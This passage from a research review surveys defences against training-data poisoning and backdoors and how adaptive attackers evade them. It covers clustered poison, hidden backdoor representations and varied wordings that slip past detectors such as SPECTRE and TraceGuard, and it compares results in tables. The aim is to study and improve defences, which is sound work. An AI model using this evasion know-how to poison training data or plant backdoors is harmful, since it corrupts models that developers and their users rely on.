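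A developer can look for coordination among websites instead of accounts. Pacheco and colleagues mention earlier work that looked for similar text published within a short time and found groups of sites posing as independent news sources. This could work on a network such as Pravda, which has its own domains. It would not work on the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, because they would be on thousands of unrelated sites. Each site's owner might have the commenters' IP addresses but would see only a few of the comments.

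Companies that train on their own users' conversations are much better placed to detect coordinated poisoning, because they already know which account wrote each conversation and when. They could look for accounts that submit unusually similar requests, as in the attack by Furukawa and Oprea, where 100 poisoned examples used only five different instructions. This would require keeping account records with the conversations, which conflicts with the common practice of removing identifying information to protect privacy.

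## Tests against attackers who know the detector

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker did not account for the detector. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the poison to pass it. Evasion has a downside for the attacker if it makes the attack succeed less often, requires more poisoned examples, or makes them easier to spot in some other way. Many defences have not been tested against adaptive attackers. *SCOUT* (2025), for instance, presents a detector for poisoned text but leaves that test to future research.

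### Poison placed close together

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tried to get past five filters that remove unusual training examples. One filter measures how far an example lies from the average of its class, and another measures that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The other three flag examples that a trained model fits badly, that lie far from their nearest neighbours, or that depart from the main directions in which the data vary. All five are population-level methods because they compare each example with the rest of the dataset, but they look for individual examples that stand out.

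The attacker could add up to 3% poisoned examples and wanted to make a simple classifier get as many ordinary inputs wrong as possible. The defender used one filter at a time to remove the most unusual 5% of each class. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters.

The attacks gather the poison in a few places. Each poisoned example then has close neighbours, and the model is more likely to fit it, because fitting one example in a group also fits the others. Grouping doesn't help against the two filters based on class averages, since 3% poison hardly moves an average, so the attacker has to keep every poisoned example within the distance those filters permit.

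With 3% poison, a spam classifier's error rose from 3% to about 24%, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even with the most effective of the five filters. Images were harder to attack. The error rose from 1% to 8% on one image dataset and hardly changed on another, which contained handwritten 1s and 7s.

An attacker can group poisoned examples without adding any. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common types of linear classifier with two classes, an attacker can replace any set of poisoned examples with copies of two, one from each class, and get the same effect. The proof assumes that the filter accepts a fixed convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. In a support vector machine, for example, each poisoned example that still affects training shifts the parameters in proportion to its features. Ten copies of the average of ten such examples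 from one class therefore have the same total effect as the originals, and the average also passes the filter because the region is convex.

The evasive attack had other limitations. The attacker needed to know the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender trained the spam filter with an algorithm or loss function the attacker did not expect, removing badly fitted examples significantly reduced the damage. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical message, so a person might easily notice them.

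The grouping could also expose the poison to other tests. At 3% poison, about 124 planted emails lie around two points in a dataset with 4,137 genuine emails. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could delete repeated examples, but reply that an attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ. Too much noise spreads the emails out and exposes them to the outlier filters again, so in practice the researchers kept two or three exact copies of each email. Deleting exact duplicates would therefore remove at least half of this poison. That might not be enough, since 1% poison already raised the error to 13% in one version of the attack.

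A near-duplicate filter would make the attack harder, because the poisoned emails would have to be close enough together to pass one test and far enough apart to pass the other. The defender could also look for unusually dense groups of emails, though genuine mass mailings form dense groups too. None of the five filters checks for near-duplicates or dense groups. The variance test from robust statistics might also find such poison, since Sever's version of it limited the damage from attacks on the same emails.

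### Hiding the clusters

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for groups of examples, so they should find poison placed close together. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) tried to hide such a group in the model's representations. Their attacker controls both the data and the training, and penalises the model whenever a second network can tell poisoned examples from clean ones by their representations.

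Tan and Shokri used CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs, with two types of network, and put a white square on 5% of the training images. The defender filtered the data using the attacker's model, then trained a new model on what remained. For activation clustering, they assumed that the defender would always delete the cluster with the larger share of poison. The table gives the range over the four combinations of dataset and network.

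| Result | Ordinary backdoored model | Model trained to hide the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poison left by spectral signatures | 0.6–2.4% | 46.9–68.5% |
| Attack success after spectral signatures | 0–1.5% | 89.9–97.3% |
| Match between clusters and true groups (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.64 |
| Attack success after activation clustering | 0–1.9% | 74.3–96.2% |

Evading the detector required control of training but no additional poisoned images. Both columns used the same images and differed only in the model, so a developer who ignores the supplied model and trains a new one on the suspect data should get results like those in the first column.

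Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, studied an attacker who controls only the data. Like the source-specific backdoor of Tang and colleagues, their attacks make the clusters harder to separate by including some correctly labeled images that contain the trigger. The triggers in the training images are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, which keeps the backdoor effective.

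The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images. Two of the attacks blend a faint pattern into the whole image, and the other two add a small patch. The table shows the share of mislabelled images that each defence found, and how often each attack worked before and after SPECTRE, the strongest of the four defences.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
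|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, ordinary | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Blended, adapted | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Patch, ordinary | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Patch, adapted | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

After any of the four defences, the adapted blended attack still worked at least 62% of the time and the adapted patch attack at least 93%.

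The attacker had to add 150 correctly labelled images for the blended attack and 300 for the patch attack, which doubled or tripled the number of altered images. The blended attack's success rate also fell by 12.5 percentage points. Qi and colleagues measured this trade-off between attack success and evading detection by varying the number of correctly labelled images while keeping the 150 mislabelled ones. With none, the blended attack worked 89% of the time and SPECTRE found 67% of the poison. With 100, the figures were 84% and 37%, and with 200 they were 74% and zero. Adding more than 200 only weakened the attack further.

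Using fewer poisoned images or varying the trigger was not enough to evade SPECTRE. It found 84% of the poison when the ordinary blended attack used only 50 images, and nearly all of it in two other attacks whose trigger varies from image to image. The adapted attacks became much easier to detect at about 1,000 mislabelled images, because the model learned a strong response to the trigger despite the disguise. An attacker who needs only 150 mislabelled images can stay well below that number.

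When Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to find the boundary that best separates poisoned from clean representations, the adapted poison still differed from the clean data, though much less than before. A defender without that knowledge would have to find the difference some other way. Screening single images might also work, because the attacks were designed to evade only cluster methods, and the 150 mislabelled images could be caught by comparing each image with its label.

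### What effective poison cannot hide

Each of these attacks hides a feature that the detector measures but the attack does not need. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for features that an attacker cannot remove without weakening the attack. The method filters collections of images paired with text, such as captions or answers to questions.

Their argument starts from the effect the attack must have. Let ΔJ be the increase in the planted behaviour caused by the poison, and suppose the attack succeeds only if ΔJ is at least κ. The poisoned examples share one or more patterns, such as a trigger or an association between two concepts. If I(z) is the contribution of pattern z and ε is the poison rate, then

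ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z),

where the sum covers all the patterns and R is whatever the sum leaves out, including interactions between examples. If R is smaller in size than κ and there are m patterns, at least one of them must satisfy

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (εm).

Some pattern must therefore make a substantial contribution, either because many poisoned examples contain it or because those examples affect the model strongly. Their effects also have to add up instead of cancelling. In a linear layer of the model, the gradients g of two examples i and j satisfy

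gᵢ · gⱼ = (hᵢ · hⱼ)(δᵢ · δⱼ),

where h is the layer's input and δ is the gradient at its output. Two examples reinforce each other when the model represents them similarly and both push its output in the same direction.

The bound becomes looser as the number of patterns grows, so an attacker who uses 50 patterns needs only a fiftieth of the effect to come from the strongest one. The bound also assumes that interactions between patterns don't produce most of the effect, which may be false for poison that works only when patterns are combined.

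### Six features and a vote

The defender cannot calculate I(z) without knowing which examples are poisoned and training the model. TraceGuard instead uses CLIP, a public model that turns images and text into comparable representations, to measure six features of each example:

- **Image-to-text support.** Take the ten most similar images and measure how closely their texts match the example's own text.
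- **Text-to-image support.** Take the ten most similar texts and compare their images with the example's own image.
- **Neighbour disagreement.** Move from the example to similar images and then to similar texts, repeat in the opposite order, and measure how much the two destinations differ.
- **Support gap.** Measure how much less similar the neighbours are in the other medium than in the one used to find them.
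- **Phrase frequency.** Find the example's most common phrase and count how much of the corpus contains it.
- **Erasure gain.** Delete one phrase at a time and measure the largest resulting increase in image-to-text support.

Suppose an attacker plants beach photographs whose captions all name one hotel. Each caption is plausible, but the most similar images show other beaches and their captions don't mention the hotel, so image-to-text support is low. Deleting the hotel's name from a planted caption raises that support.

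Genuine examples can have unusual values too, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It then looks for a group with a much higher average count than the rest of the corpus. To refine the group, it looks for an uncommon phrase that many members share, or a sharp drop in a feature's values just below the top of a ranking. TraceGuard uses the size of the final group to decide how much data to remove, so the defender does not need to know the poison rate.

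On the largest corpus, about 592,000 examples, the measured stages took three to four hours on a server with six high-end GPUs. If the time grew in proportion to corpus size, 100 million examples would take about three to four weeks.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attacks against models that match images with text or write text about images. They compared it with a caption-match score and with VDC, which uses a language model to check whether each image agrees with its text. Both judge one image-text pair at a time. The third method in the table compares how densely examples are packed in a model's representations.

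| Method | Average recall | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption-match score | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Local density | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The average for the caption-match score is a poor guide to how it did on individual attacks, because it caught more than 90% of the poison in six attacks and less than 10% in ten others. TraceGuard's recall was at least 90% in every attack. After training on the filtered data, the attack success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases.

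The choice of examples mattered more than the amount of data removed. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, removing the examples TraceGuard selected left a success rate of 4%, compared with 89% when the same number were removed at random. Against ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard found 91% of the poison but did not reduce the attack's success. Removing all the poison in a separate run reduced the success rate from 81% to 2%, so the examples TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

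Li and colleagues also made weak, medium and strong versions of five attacks at a fixed poison rate. In the stronger versions, the poisoned examples differed more from clean ones on some of the six features, as expected from the argument. At a false positive rate of 5%, the caption-match score detected at most 13% of the poisoned examples in the strong versions. This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where the same kind of score detected 98% of the poisoned examples in BadCLIP, one of the five attacks.

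The choice of CLIP model also affected the results considerably. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 tests with four other pairs of image and text encoders. Averaging their figures for individual attacks gives a mean recall of 72%, 67%, 63% and 28% for these pairs, compared with 98% for the default. Recall for BadCLIP++ was 100% with one alternative and 1% with another. Whether a detector can find an influence that the attack needs may therefore depend on which model's representations it uses.

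### Evading TraceGuard

For the adaptive tests, Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard, including its CLIP model. The attacker could vary the wording of the poisoned text, alter the images to make their neighbourhoods look more normal, or both. The poison rate stayed the same. The table shows some results for two of the three attacks, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Success before filtering | Poison found | Success after filtering |
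|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, eight wordings | 87.2% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, altered images | 8.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++, altered images and four wordings | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, eight wordings | 11.5% | 29.3% | 28.8% |

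The BadCLIP++ attacker escaped detection by altering the images and using four wordings, but the attack then worked only 8% of the time even without a defence. Altering the images alone weakened the attack just as much, and TraceGuard still found nearly all of the poison. The loss of success therefore came from the image changes, not from evasion itself, and a more skilful attacker might find a change that weakens the attack less. So the result gives only limited support to the argument that effective poison cannot hide. Li and colleagues note that it does not show that every successful evasion must weaken the attack in this way.

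The Text-Guided Backdoor activates on an ordinary word. Using two wordings reduced the detector's recall to 13%. The attack's success rate before filtering rose from 26.5% to 33.9%, but the three training runs varied widely, so the rise may be due to chance. With filtering, the attack still worked about 16% of the time, ten times the original attack's rate after filtering. The version with eight wordings seemed to succeed more often after filtering than before, but its runs varied just as much.

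TraceGuard's features may be poor predictors of how much an example contributes to the Text-Guided Backdoor attack. Li and colleagues compared each feature with a gradient-based estimate of that contribution. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.26 for the Text-Guided Backdoor, while the best correlations for BadCLIP were 0.76. If a feature has little to do with an example's contribution, an attacker can change the feature without reducing that contribution.

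*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested an attacker who trained a model to suppress the signal that a detector uses. The backdoor disappeared along with the signal, which fits the idea of a trade-off between evading detection and keeping the backdoor. However, that detector examines inputs to a trained model, so the result may not apply to poisoned datasets.

### Rare poison and clean data

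Li and colleagues also varied the poison rate in four attacks. With BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found none of the poison at any of the four rates tested between 0% and 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. At a rate of 20%, it found all the poison. Yet it also found every poisoned BadCLIP++ example in the main comparison, where the figures imply a poison rate of only about 0.3%. The tests at different rates used resampled corpora, so the makeup of the clean data may matter as much as the amount of poison.

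More poison did not always make detection easier. For an attack triggered by an everyday concept, recall fell from 100% at a poison rate of 10% to 3% at a rate of 20%. Detection was also unreliable when a dataset combined several attacks. In a dataset with four attacks, TraceGuard found three but missed BadCLIP++ almost completely. When the dataset contained only BadCLIP++ and a simple patch attack, it found BadCLIP++ but missed nearly all of the patch attack.

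TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from unpoisoned single-source corpora and 20% from an unpoisoned corpus that mixed several sources. In the mixed corpus, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. Its rules always select some group to remove, so developers cannot use it to determine whether a dataset contains poison. The uneven removal could also change the balance of the training data.

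### Three strategies compared

An attacker can plant a few strong examples, many weak ones that resemble one another, or many weak ones that vary. The table compares these strategies using the adaptive tests and earlier results. "Presumed" marks entries based on reasoning rather than a direct experiment.

| Strategy | Screening single examples | Comparing many examples | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
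| A few strong examples | Catches gibberish or obvious harm but can miss ordinary-looking text | Presumed to miss most, unless they share something new to the corpus | Presumed: each example is easier to notice |
| Many weak, similar examples | Presumed to miss most | Outlier filters missed them in the tests by Koh and colleagues; presumed visible to tests for near-copies or dense groups | No extra examples for simple classifiers, but detailed knowledge of the data and training |
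| Many weak, varied examples | Missed nearly all of the poison in *Phantom Transfer* | SPECTRE found 0–7% of the adapted poison of Qi and colleagues; TraceGuard found 13–100% after Li and colleagues varied the wording | Two to three times as many altered images and 2 to 13 points less success for Qi and colleagues; no clear loss in one TraceGuard test |

The categories are rough. The emails that Koh and colleagues planted resemble one another, but each considerably affects the classifier. The mislabelled images of Qi and colleagues vary in appearance, but checking each label might catch them.

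The least-tested part of the table concerns attacks that use a few strong examples. None of the adaptive experiments above measured how much weaker an attack becomes when its examples must pass a screen for harmful content, or how many more examples it then needs. *Phantom Transfer* comes closest, because its attacker discarded every answer that a language-model judge flagged as suspicious, but it did not report how well the attack would have worked with those answers included.

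The second gap is the lack of a direct test on grouped poison. Such a test would require the attack from Koh and colleagues to evade a near-duplicate filter as well as the outlier filters, and would measure how much damage it could still do. Varied poison also needs an experiment, in which the attacker keeps the examples individually harmless, mixes them with a large clean majority and adapts them to evade a test of the whole dataset.

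None of these studies tests an attacker who adapts to both kinds of detector at once. Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with two clustering methods on four text attacks. All three methods reduced the attacks' success to zero or nearly zero, but the attacks were not designed to evade any of them. Li and colleagues ran both kinds of detector on the original 19 attacks, but used only TraceGuard on the adapted versions. An attacker who varies the captions to evade TraceGuard might make them match the images less well, which a caption-match score could detect.

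Testing two detectors separately does not show how well they would work together. If a screen and a population test each miss 10% of ordinary poison, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the poison passes both. But an adaptive attacker can search for examples like that 1% and plant only those. If such examples have less effect, the attacker needs more of them, and the statistical theory suggests that a larger number is easier to detect as a group. FRAUDAR gives a provable limit on how many fake links between accounts can escape detection. To measure a similar limit for training data, researchers could adapt one attack to evade the screen, then the population test, then both, and record how many examples it needs each time to reach the same success rate.
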